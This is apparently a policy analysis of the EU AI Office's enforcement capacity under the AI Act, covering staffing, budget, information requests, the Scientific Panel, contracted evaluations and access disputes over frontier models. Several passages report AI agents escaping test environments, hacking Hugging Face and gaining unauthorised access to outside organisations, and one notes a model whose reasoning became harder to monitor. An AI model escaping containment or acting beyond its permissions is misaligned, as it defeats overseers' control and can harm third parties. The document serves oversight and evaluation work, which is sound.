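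The formula also doesn't show peaks within a year. If 20 models from before August 2025 were still on the EU market when their transition period ends in August 2027, and each brought a first report that takes 300 hours to review, the AI Office would have 6,000 hours of extra work at roughly the same time.

### The first requests for information

The Office can also add to its own workload by requesting information from companies. On 24 August 2026 it sent its first formal requests under Article 91. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that they went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. The Commission confirmed the number but at first named no recipients, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

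That is at least two and a half times the number of developers on Epoch AI's list, so most of the recipients probably have no systemic-risk model. The workload formula leaves them out.

In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission had approached developers that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered its informal questions about copyright. The Commission asked all of them to explain in detail how they comply with EU copyright rules.

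Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, as Mätzler reports. Virkkunen described the topics to Euractiv:

- how they protect models and the infrastructure behind them, including against theft by people or by AI
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

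According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel in October that the security questions also covered whether models run in environments they can't escape.

Not every advanced developer received these questions. Virkkunen said the Office had already been in close dialogue with some developers for months, and Cornelißen found that the requests went mainly to companies outside those informal talks. This seems a sensible use of limited staff, since the Office has the most to learn from companies it hasn't been talking to.

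The Office soon moved from dialogue to formal requests with OpenAI and Anthropic. During the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to a Euronews report cited by Constantin, both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests. It isn't clear whether OpenAI and Anthropic had been among the August recipients.

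The scientific panel contributed at least some of the questions to the two companies after a special meeting on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result. The panel's help saved the Office some of the drafting, but Office staff still have to assess the answers.

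The Office's staff may also have to defend their right to ask about incidents. Lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that the Act's research exemption covers model testing, and both incidents happened during tests. The Commission's view that the duties start with pre-training suggests that the Act does apply to testing. Such a dispute requires legal as well as technical staff, and its outcome will affect how many future incidents the Office can investigate.

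Even for a routine request, the Commission may have to ask more than once. According to Euractiv, if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request, and the company then risks a fine if it still doesn't respond.

Providers that haven't signed the Code are likely to take more of this effort. Christoph notes that the Commission has told them to expect more requests and to supply more detailed information. He identifies Meta as the most prominent non-signatory. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* says that most of the relevant providers have signed. That keeps the average hours per provider down, but new providers could raise it if they don't sign.

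### Tasks added by the AI Omnibus

The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, gave the Office two groups of finished AI products to supervise in addition to the models.

The AI Office supervises some AI systems as well as models, including systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. ChatGPT is an example, because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its model. If another company builds a tutoring app on the same model, a national authority normally supervises the app, while the AI Office supervises only the model.

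The other group consists of AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission designates these services under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, when they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Office supervises an AI assistant built into a social network of that size even if the network uses another company's model.

For these products, the Office enforces the Act's bans, such as the ban on AI systems that manipulate people in harmful ways. It also enforces the transparency rules that took effect in August 2026, which require chatbots to tell people that they are talking to an AI, deepfakes to carry labels, and AI-generated content to carry marks that software can detect. Anyone can use the Office's online tool to report a suspected violation by a provider of these systems.

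A company with a single model above 10^25 FLOP can build a chatbot, a coding tool and an image editor on it, and the Office then has three products to supervise. This work has little to do with the number of models, so the workload formula would need another term for products, and possibly one for users.

There is no good public estimate of the size of that term. According to the European Commission, more than 180 organisations have signed a separate code on transparency for AI-generated content, but the Office supervises only some of them.

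If a chatbot misbehaves, an Office with authority over both model and product can examine the model's training and the product's safeguards without waiting for a national regulator to ask it for help. But Christoph warned in May 2026, before the EU adopted the changes, that the new responsibilities would worsen the Office's shortage of resources.

The Omnibus also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, to 2027 and 2028. Once they apply, the Office will have to enforce them for high-risk systems in its two groups of products.

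## Staff, money and recruitment

In mid-2026 the AI Office had a little over 140 staff, only about 40 of them in the AI Safety unit, which assesses the most advanced models. The public figures look inconsistent mainly because they cover different groups of people.

| Date | Staff | Who the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about 85 | Whole Office |
| Mid-2025 | more than 100 | Whole Office |
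| Autumn 2025 | more than 125 | Whole Office |
| June 2026 | more than 140 | Whole Office |
| June 2026 | more than 40 | AI Safety unit |
| Late July 2026 | 36 | AI Safety unit |
| Late July 2026 | 71 | AI Safety unit and Regulation and Compliance unit |
| Late September 2026 | about 40 | AI Safety unit |

### How the Office grew

The Office took about two years to reach its planned starting size. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported the Commission's announcement in May 2024 that the Office would have more than 140 staff when it began work that June. Six months after the launch, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, put the actual total at around 85 in *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024). He complained that only about 30 of these staff worked specifically on implementing the Act.

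The AI Office had more than 100 staff by mid-2025, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*. That autumn, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the total at more than 125 and reported plans to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, which would have made about 160. The next official total was lower. Commissioner Virkkunen told Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI Safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Either recruitment fell short or people left, but the size of the gap is uncertain because "more than 140" is only a minimum. The European Commission still had "more than 125" on its website in May 2026, probably because nobody had updated the page.

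The figures for the AI Safety unit are harder to reconcile. Virkkunen gave a figure of "over 40" a few weeks before The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported 36. The newest figure, about 40, is from a New York Times article of 27 September, which Uuk (2026) summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The unit may have lost several people and replaced them, but it's more likely that the counts differ in whether they include groups such as experts on loan from national governments or recruits who haven't started yet. A range of 36 to just over 40 is precise enough for most purposes.

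Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports a combined staff of 71 in the AI Safety unit and the Regulation and Compliance unit. If 36 of them were in AI Safety, about 35 worked on compliance. These two units do most of the enforcement and make up roughly half of the Office.

### The posts planned for 2027

In July 2026 the Commission invited applications for about 40 further jobs in the same two units, and it expects to fill them during 2027. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) describes posts for technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals, but doesn't give the number of each. The Commission reserves the right to postpone or stop the recruitment, depending on the 2027 budget and the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034.

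Many of the 40 posts probably exist because of the finished products that the AI Omnibus added to the Office's work, so they should not all be counted as additions to the AI Safety unit. The Commission estimated that this work would take 53 full-time staff in the financial statement attached to its Omnibus proposal, published by the Council of the EU. It planned to move 15 people from other tasks and recruit 38. Bertuzzi (2025) reported a plan to hire 53 more people in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, but that figure seems to have included the 15 already there.

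Just before the enforcement powers took effect, McNeil (2026) reported in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These are probably the same 38 posts mentioned earlier, and probably most of the "approximately 40" in the July call. In a separate vacancy notice for an administrative assistant, the European Commission (2026) also linked its current recruitment to the Act's Article 75, which covers AI products.

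Some of the new staff will still work on models. The technology specialists' tasks include testing general-purpose models for systemic risks, and an engineer who examines a chatbot for the Office will learn something about the model behind it. But the Commission calculated the 53 posts from the new product work alone, with no allowance for growth in the number of models.

The 15 transfers will also leave fewer staff working on models if any of those transferred worked on them before. The Commission wrote in November 2025 that its AI Office staff were already fully occupied with implementing the Act, and that current levels were "only sufficient for the current scope of supervision". Ten of the 15 were to be officials or contract staff taking on the new enforcement work, and the other five were to run IT tools and a regulatory sandbox, a testing environment for companies.

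### The budget

The Office's costs fall under several Commission budget lines. Transformer, citing the think tank Center for Future Generations, put the Office's funding at €46.5 million. This is a starting sum, not a yearly budget.

The Omnibus statement gives more detail, but only for the new product work. The Commission expected this work to cost about €4.1 million in 2026, with the extra staff in place for half the year, and €7.7 million in 2027. For 2027 it budgeted €4.86 million for 48 contract staff and seconded experts, or about €101,000 each, and €940,000 for five permanent officials, or €188,000 each. These figures are costs to the EU budget, not salaries, but the difference between them helps explain why the Commission relies so heavily on contract staff.

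Most of the money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, which funds digital technology in the EU. The Commission planned to take the 2027 sum from the programme's AI budget, so more money for supervision means less for AI projects. It justified this by saying that the Omnibus changes would help accelerate AI development and deployment in Europe. In slides for national officials, published in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission also argued that central supervision would save staff, because national authorities would need 117 people to do the work the Commission expected to do with 53.

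The Office also competes with the rest of the Commission for posts. Proposals for new EU laws since 2021 have created a need for more than 1,660 full-time staff. According to a budget document from the Council of the EU, the institutions met this need only by moving existing staff. In March 2024, before the Office opened, the Future of Life Institute (2024), a campaign group, urged the Commission to solve its funding problem.

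### Why hiring is slow

Transformer found AI Office jobs advertised at $55,000 to $120,000 a year, with little tax, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that the Commission's rigid pay scales leave little room to offer more. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who worked on the Act, said the salaries would be considered good in almost any other sector but "don't compete" in this one.

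Hiring is also slow. Candidates for the 2027 posts must register in the database of EPSO, the EU's recruitment office, and separately tell the AI Office they are interested. When a post opens, the Office searches the database and may invite the best matches to an interview, a computer-based multiple-choice test, or both. To be hired by the European Commission, candidates must pass the test and have a medical check. The Office opened its first call for technology specialists in March 2024, and the Commission was still recruiting from it that December. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited.

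Only EU citizens can apply, and they need a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of a second. This excludes most of the world's AI researchers, including British ones. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface considers the pool of European specialists very small, even before pay narrows it further. Many move to the United States, and those who stay in Europe often prefer cities such as London, Paris or Amsterdam to Brussels.

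Transformer also reported pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, which is probably a smaller obstacle than the citizenship rule. In a July 2026 vacancy notice, the European Commission (2026) encouraged applications from 14 underrepresented countries, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, but said it would hire on merit and reserve no posts by nationality. Baneth doubts there is a formal rule on balancing nationalities, though he thinks there is an implicit political wish for a diverse staff.

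The contracts may deter applicants. A first contract lasts one year, and specialists spend nine months of it on probation. The Commission can renew it up to a total of six years. Six years is a reasonable length for a job in technology, but the limit means the Office will keep losing people who have learned how particular providers work. The Commission has at least five years to impose a fine, so an investigation could outlast the contract of the person who opened it.

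Anyone who starts in 2027 will still be on probation on 2 August that year, when providers of older models must comply in full. The new staff may be useful by then, but they will have little experience of the job.

The Office has hired some strong specialists. Jan Brauner, the first member of the AI Safety unit, came from Oxford and the research organisation RAND. Simon Möller came from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute. Two hiring rounds in 2024 brought in 27 technology specialists. Virkkunen told Parliament that most of the AI Safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Pay isn't the only reason people choose a job, and few other jobs come with legal powers over the leading AI companies. But at least two people left the Office for the UK institute in 2025.

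### Two long vacancies

The AI Safety unit had no permanent head for its first 18 months. In June 2024, Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024) passed on a report that the job would go to Dragoș Tudorache, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act. The post was still empty when the duties for systemic-risk models took effect in August 2025. The Commission later chose Matthieu Delescluse, who has two decades of experience in digital policy (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*).

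Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. The post was still vacant a year later, and the Commission appointed Alessandro Abate only in 2026. The adviser's job includes evaluating general-purpose models, so the Office lacked its most senior scientist while it was preparing to supervise them. The vacancy at the head of the AI Safety unit may have mattered more, because it is hard to recruit good people when nobody can tell them who will lead their team.

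### The UK's larger institute

The UK's AI Security Institute, the obvious comparison, had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. It started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million.

The UK body enforces no law, so its staff can concentrate on studying advanced AI, while the AI Office must also write guidelines, answer complaints, build legal cases and promote AI in Europe. Comparing the UK body's 250 people with the Office's 140 therefore understates the difference in technical capacity. If a bare majority of the 40 people in the Office's AI Safety unit are technical, the unit has a little over 20 technical staff, compared with about 90 at the UK body. Other parts of the Office have technical staff too, but probably not enough to close the gap.

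The UK government freed its AI Security Institute from much of the usual bureaucracy. The institute can pay more than normal civil service rates and can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. It has recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. To recruit in the same way, the AI Office would need changes to the EU's staff rules as well as a larger budget.

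### A fee on AI companies

In 2024, Voss noted that Virkkunen had promised the Commission's Digital Services Act (DSA) team 200 staff by the end of 2025, and he wanted the same for AI. Christoph adds that the DSA team could draw on years of experience enforcing EU competition law.

The AI Act has no supervision fee for model providers, so their supervision depends on the EU budget. By contrast, Article 43 of the Digital Services Act lets the Commission charge very large platforms and search engines a yearly fee to cover the cost of supervising them, up to 0.05% of their worldwide annual net income.

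There doesn't appear to be a formal proposal to change this. The Omnibus proposal did include a fee, but only for companies whose high-risk AI products need an independent check before sale. The Commission didn't plan to use fees to fund any of the 53 new posts.

A supervisory fee could be a tiny share of a large AI company's revenue. At the Commission's cost of about €101,000 per contract post, 100 more people would cost around €10 million a year. Christoph's estimate of a maximum fine for Alphabet implies a turnover of more than €300 billion, so Alphabet could pay for all 100 with about 0.003% of its revenue. Unlike the current arrangement, a fee would also bring in more money as more companies crossed the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

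The case against a fee is that companies already pay to comply with the Act, and a flat charge would burden smaller European developers such as Mistral the most. A charge based on income, like the one in the DSA, would largely avoid this. But it wouldn't solve the recruitment problems, because the pay scales and the citizenship rule would stay the same.

OpenAI may already be paying the DSA fee. Uuk's newsletter reports that the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which brings it under the fee rules. But the fee funds DSA supervision, not the AI Office's work on OpenAI's models. Lena-Maria Böswald of Interface has recommended that the two teams connect their risk assessments, which could save some duplicated work.

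### How many people would be enough

Voss called for more than 200 people in the AI Safety and compliance units by the end of 2025. The units had 71 in July 2026, about a third of that. Filling all 40 planned posts would bring them to 111.

Pour Demain, a think tank, has made a smaller request with a later deadline. Christoph reports that the think tank found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That target looks achievable. The number of people working on the Act rose from about 30 in December 2024 to 71 about 19 months later, an increase of about 26 a year. At that rate, the two units would reach 160 around the end of 2029, although some of those people would supervise products and wouldn't count towards the target.

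On 18 May 2026, five MEPs from different political groups wrote to the Commission about the Office's resources. According to The Next Web, they warned that the Office was not on course to match the size and difficulty of the work ahead of it. Voss signed the letter along with Brando Benifei, Sergey Lagodinsky, Kim van Sparrentak and Kristian Vigenin. Voss's signature is significant because he belongs to the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. That autumn, he told a Politico podcast that enforcement was still "not on the level" he would like.

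After revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, Piotr Müller, a Polish MEP, asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical ability to enforce its rules. In her answer, Virkkunen defended the Office's capacity. She gave the staff numbers and pointed to support from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to which Anthropic had offered access to Mythos. She also noted that from August providers would have to comply with requests for information and access.

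These are fair points, but they only partly answer Müller. Stronger powers make it easier to get information, but someone still has to analyse it. ENISA can help with cyberattacks but has no special expertise in areas such as biological weapons. As reported, Virkkunen also gave no estimate of how many people the work on models requires. The Commission has shown with the 53 product posts that it can produce such an estimate, and one for models would be useful.

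### Staff per model

Dividing the AI Safety unit's staff by the number of models above 10^25 FLOP gives a rough idea of how thinly the unit could be spread. In the table, 40 is roughly the unit's current size, 60 is its size if it received half of the posts planned for 2027, and 80 is its size if it received all of them.

| Models above the line | 40 staff | 60 staff | 80 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
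| 33 (Epoch AI's count, mid-2025) | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 77 (median forecast, end of 2026) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 165 (median forecast, end of 2028) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

If the unit stays at 40 people and Kumar and Manning's median forecast is right, it will have one person for every four models at the end of 2028, down from one for every two at the end of 2026. Keeping the 2026 ratio would take about 86 people. Even all 40 new posts wouldn't quite be enough, and the unit is unlikely to get them all.

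The real ratio is probably better than this. The number of models counted under the law is likely to be lower than the forecast, and many older models need little attention. Lawyers in the compliance unit also work on general-purpose models, and the Office can bring in outside evaluators. But not everyone in the AI Safety unit supervises models full time, since some must manage the team or develop testing methods.

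Hours measure the workload better than the number of models does. With the illustrative values from the previous section, the yearly workload was 31,950 hours in the smaller case and 66,750 in the larger one. If each person works about 1,600 hours a year, that requires 20 and 42 full-time staff. A unit of 40 could therefore nearly manage the larger case, with 165 models and 40 providers, if its staff did nothing else. But the formula leaves out formal information requests, the Office's own testing and the new product work. If new frontier releases also rose to 60 a year, the work would need about 87 people, not counting those tasks.

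## Testing a model independently: access, evaluators and cost

The AI Office has been able to test models itself under Article 92 since 2 August 2026, but by early December it didn't appear to have announced any evaluations.

### How an evaluation works

The Office needs one of two legal grounds to test a model. It can test for compliance only after requesting documents and finding them insufficient. It can investigate the systemic risks of a model above 10^25 FLOP without requesting documents first. The European Commission's consolidated text of Article 92 mentions only a qualified alert as a reason for such an investigation, but a serious incident could presumably be another.

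The formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic that Constantin reported in October could lead directly to compliance evaluations. If the companies' answers leave important questions open, the Office will have met the condition for testing their models.

Before an evaluation, the Office must consult the board of member-state representatives but doesn't need its agreement. The Office may also hold a structured dialogue with the provider about internal testing, safeguards and procedures. This can save time because evaluators learn which tests the provider has already run and which systems they will need to see.

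The Commission then requests access through a decision that must give the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the possible fines. Under the Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026, the decision must also specify the technical means of access, and it can set minimum connection speeds. An evaluator may have to run thousands of long tasks, and a slow connection could stretch a test from weeks to months. Besides code and weights, the Commission can ask for access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and for the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs.

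The Future of Life Institute (2026) supported these broad access powers in its feedback on the draft. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that the detail is useful because outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which makes their results less reliable. The Code of Practice asks providers to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. The regulation is more specific, but only for evaluations that the Commission orders.

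A provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons, and the Commission must consider whether the delay would harm the investigation.

The Office's own staff or independent experts can run the tests. The Commission can choose experts from a standing list after an open call, hire them through public procurement, or directly appoint members of the Scientific Panel. It must consider any contracts the experts have had with the model's provider or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify anyone, but they could limit the choice of experts, since many people learn to test frontier models by working for the companies that make them. The experts must also have adequate security, which will be demanding if they handle model weights.

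A provider can object to an expert but has no veto. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the legal criteria.

The Commission decides how to respond to the result. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can request measures to reduce it. Evidence of a breach can lead to a fine. The Commission can also conclude that the model is acceptable and take no further action.

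A provider that refuses access to its model or ignores a request for information faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks a substantive duty. For a provider with a turnover below €500 million, that maximum is €15 million. Withholding documents that might lead to an evaluation therefore carries as large a potential fine as refusing the evaluation itself.

### The Scientific Panel and the adviser

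The Scientific Panel has 60 members, the most the law allows. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) reserves at least four-fifths of the seats for nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The rest can come from anywhere, so the panel can include Americans and Britons whom the Office couldn't hire as staff. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, members serve renewable two-year terms, and most work in universities. Their expertise includes model evaluation, cyberattacks and the measurement of training compute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair.

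Panel members work on individual tasks rather than as a standing team of testers. For each task, the Commission can appoint one member to lead and two to contribute. It pays them for tasks the AI Office requests, so members who prepare a qualified alert on their own initiative apparently do so unpaid. National authorities can also ask for the panel's help. If all 60 members worked ten days a year, they would contribute 4,800 hours, about as much as three full-time staff.

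The panel's judgement is more valuable than the hours its members work. A qualified alert, which takes 31 votes, requires the Office to make a decision. With the backing of 20 members, the lead member on a task can ask the Office to obtain information from a provider, but the Office can refuse. The panel can't order a company to do anything or start an evaluation itself. It first met in person on 23 November 2026, at what the European Commission calls the panel's second regular meeting.

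Alessandro Abate, the Lead Scientific Adviser, can improve the design of an evaluation and spot weak results, but one adviser adds little capacity to run tests. The European Commission also lists innovation and adoption among his subjects. In November it still listed him as a member of the panel, so the help available from the panel and from the adviser partly overlaps.

### The Joint Research Centre

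The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service, runs the panel's secretariat with the AI Office and studies how to evaluate general-purpose models. In a JRC report, Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommend reserving the most expensive safety tests for models that pass a set capability threshold or that companies intend for high-risk uses. They also want better standard benchmarks, which would make it easier to decide which models need those tests.

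The JRC can help the Office choose methods and check their quality. But it works for the whole Commission, and it can't test a closed model on its own authority because the power to demand access comes from Article 92.

### The €9 million tender

Most of the outside testing capacity comes from contractors. The Commission opened a €9 million tender in spring 2025, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, divides the work into six lots:

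1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks
2. cyberattacks
3. loss of control over a model
4. harmful manipulation
5. sociotechnical risks
6. software, cloud support and methods for testing AI agents

The contractors hold workshops with the Office on the five risk areas to work out how a model could cause harm and what level of capability would be worrying. They then build new tests and adapt existing public ones. The new tests belong to the Commission and stay private, which makes it harder for a company to train its model to pass them. The Office can also order more complex work, including adversarial testing (red-teaming) and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people carry out a dangerous task.

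FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, leads the CBRN lot and will work on it for three years, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models AI risks. Three subcontractors also contribute expertise. FAR.AI is itself a subcontractor for red-teaming on the manipulation lot. Technopolis Group describes its own role in the sociotechnical lot in *AI safety project work* (2026). Both announcements date from February 2026, so at least part of the programme was under way six months before the Office gained its enforcement powers. Public announcements don't make clear who leads the other four lots.

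The funding is modest for this much work. If the six lots were equal and each lasted three years, each would have €500,000 a year. In the CBRN lot, six organisations would share that sum, which would pay for about five people at the Commission's own cost of €101,000 per contract post. Besides examining models, the organisations have to run workshops, build tests and brief the Office on new developments.

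The contractors have no legal right to access a provider's systems. They can test models that are publicly available or that a company agrees to share. For anything else, they depend on the Commission to order access. The Commission would also have to confirm that they are independent before appointing them to an Article 92 evaluation.

### The dispute over access to Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos showed how little the Office could do before it had that power. Mythos is exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in computer systems, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). Defenders can use this ability to repair software, but attackers can use it too. Virkkunen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, said advanced AI can produce software exploits in minutes or hours, while a major vulnerability can cost more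 than €1 million on the grey market.

In May 2026, a European Parliament committee debated these risks. Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* reported that two political groups regretted Anthropic's refusal to take part. Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told MEPs that the Commission would be able to demand access for evaluations from 2 August; until then, it had to negotiate.

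By June, Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access, according to Pisonero Hernández. But in late July, The Next Web reported that the AI Office and its external evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Mythos.

ENISA received Mythos 5 in September. Anthropic had released the model to selected partners three months earlier, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with the company. He added that OpenAI had already given ENISA its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. ENISA got access to Mythos less than six weeks after the Office's new powers took effect. Those powers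 may have helped, but the Commission didn't present the access as the result of a formal request.

By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, and Nieuws.nl reported that ENISA did not yet have access to it. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, notes that Anthropic also withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute before release. The institute has far more technical staff than the AI Office but no legal right to a model, so the episode suggests that expertise alone doesn't secure access.

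Anthropic had a plausible reason for caution, because every additional user of a model that can break into systems is another possible source of a leak. That reason is weaker for a public cybersecurity agency than for most users, and it doesn't justify a three-month wait for access the company had already promised.

ENISA can use its access to learn what Mythos means for European cybersecurity, but this is not an Article 92 evaluation. The AI Office is responsible for judging whether Anthropic's safety procedures comply with the Act, and Regnier's announcement covered only ENISA, not the AI Office or its contractors.

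As part of its action plan on cybersecurity and AI, the Commission has promised a blueprint for "structured access", meaning agreed conditions under which outsiders can examine a model. It doesn't appear to have published the text. An agreed procedure would be most useful to bodies such as ENISA that can't invoke Article 92 themselves. It could also save the AI Office months of negotiation over each new model, if it covered updates such as Mythos 5.1.

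### Evaluators inside the laboratories

A more ambitious proposal is to station evaluators inside the companies. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, the AI Office invited experts to a January 2027 online workshop on "embedded evaluations". In these evaluations, qualified outsiders get access similar to an employee's for an extended period, so they can use internal models, read documents and talk to staff.

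The main advantage of embedding evaluators in a company is that they can see what it does between releases. An ordinary test covers one version of a model, and the provider knows which version it is handing over. An evaluator who works in the company for months can follow models used only internally, read incident records and notice when a new training method makes old tests less useful.

Hungary wants to go further. *Tanács Zoltán* (Bede, 2026) reports that it proposed a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts in an informal discussion paper published in October. The team would join companies' work during development and testing, assess the risks, and could slow or stop the development of a model it judged dangerous. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, argued on 1 December that companies' voluntary commitments aren't sufficient and that Europe would achieve more by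 acting together than country by country.

Anthropic recently withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute. A few days later, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed it to embedded outside evaluators. Martino Lena thinks Anthropic could have made both decisions in good faith, but objects that voluntary commitments leave safety dependent on companies choosing well. A legal duty to give evaluators access would make that access less dependent on commercial pressure or on who runs the company.

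There are also good arguments against the Hungarian plan. Placing three people in each of five companies would take 15 specialists, more than a third of the AI Safety unit, and spread the AI Office's staff even more thinly. People who spend a year alongside a company's researchers may start to share their assumptions or hope to work there. The Office is aware of this risk and has put cooling-off periods and the rotation of evaluators on the workshop's agenda. It also asks what evaluators may publish, and on what grounds a company can delay or redact their findings. The public would gain much less from the arrangement if companies could suppress embarrassing findings.

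Better access also leaves some disagreements unresolved. Martino Lena points out that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though its own tests showed that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. An embedded evaluator could confirm the measurements, but someone would still have to decide whether the loss was acceptable. She proposes that the Office keep a public list of the points at which a provider must explain such choices. This would complement embedded evaluation.

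The power to stop development is the hardest part legally. The AI Act lets the Commission restrict a model's availability on the European market, but doesn't expressly let it halt a training run in California. Lawyers already dispute whether the Act covers testing before release, so Hungary's version would probably need new legislation and the cooperation of other governments. A temporary embedded evaluation looks more practical. Under Article 92, the Commission can already demand the same access that a provider's employees have, as long as it has a legal ground and the access suits the purpose of the evaluation.

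### What makes a test expensive

Asking a chatbot a few hundred multiple-choice questions costs little, but a full evaluation of a frontier model is expensive, mainly because the evaluator needs specialists and has to run long, realistic tasks many times.

Each risk area needs different experts. A biologist can judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work, but not whether its attack on a computer network would succeed. An uplift study also needs volunteers, some working with the model and some without it, and experts to grade both groups' results.

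Then there is chance. An AI agent may complete a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so evaluators have to repeat it. The number of runs needed to estimate a success rate is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

Here p is the true success rate and e is the margin of error at 95% confidence. Halving the margin of error quadruples the number of runs required. For a model that succeeds half the time, a margin of 10 percentage points requires about 96 runs, and a margin of 5 points requires about 384.

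Detecting rare behaviour takes still more runs. If an agent tries to escape its test environment once in every 1,000 runs, evaluators need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At an illustrative €30 per run, that would cost €90,000 for a single type of behaviour.

Evaluators also need longer tasks to test agents as they improve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks.

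Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold in a year. A set of tasks that is hard enough today may therefore be far too easy in 12 months, when the contractors on the Commission's three-year tender will still be using and extending theirs. Longer tasks also cost more to check on people. If one skilled person attempts each task, 100 one-hour tasks take 100 hours of work, and 100 tasks of 27 hours each take 2,700.

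If a model refuses a dangerous task, the evaluator can't tell whether it could have done it. Martino Lena describes how OpenAI counted GPT-6 Astra's refusals as successes in some tests, assuming the model could have done the task. This is cautious, but it can overstate the model's ability. An evaluator with employee-level access may be able to test a version that refuses less, but this would require another round of runs.

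Evaluators also have to test new versions. Further training or new tools can change what a model can do, even when the two releases legally count as one model, so an evaluation of Mythos 5 doesn't establish how Mythos 5.1 behaves. The second test should be cheaper because evaluators can reuse their tasks and equipment, but they still have to run the important parts again.

The AI Office could test a model with downloadable weights without asking the developer for access, but it would still have to pay to rent a lot of hardware for a large one. For example, The Next Web reported that the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each.

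### How many evaluations the Office could afford

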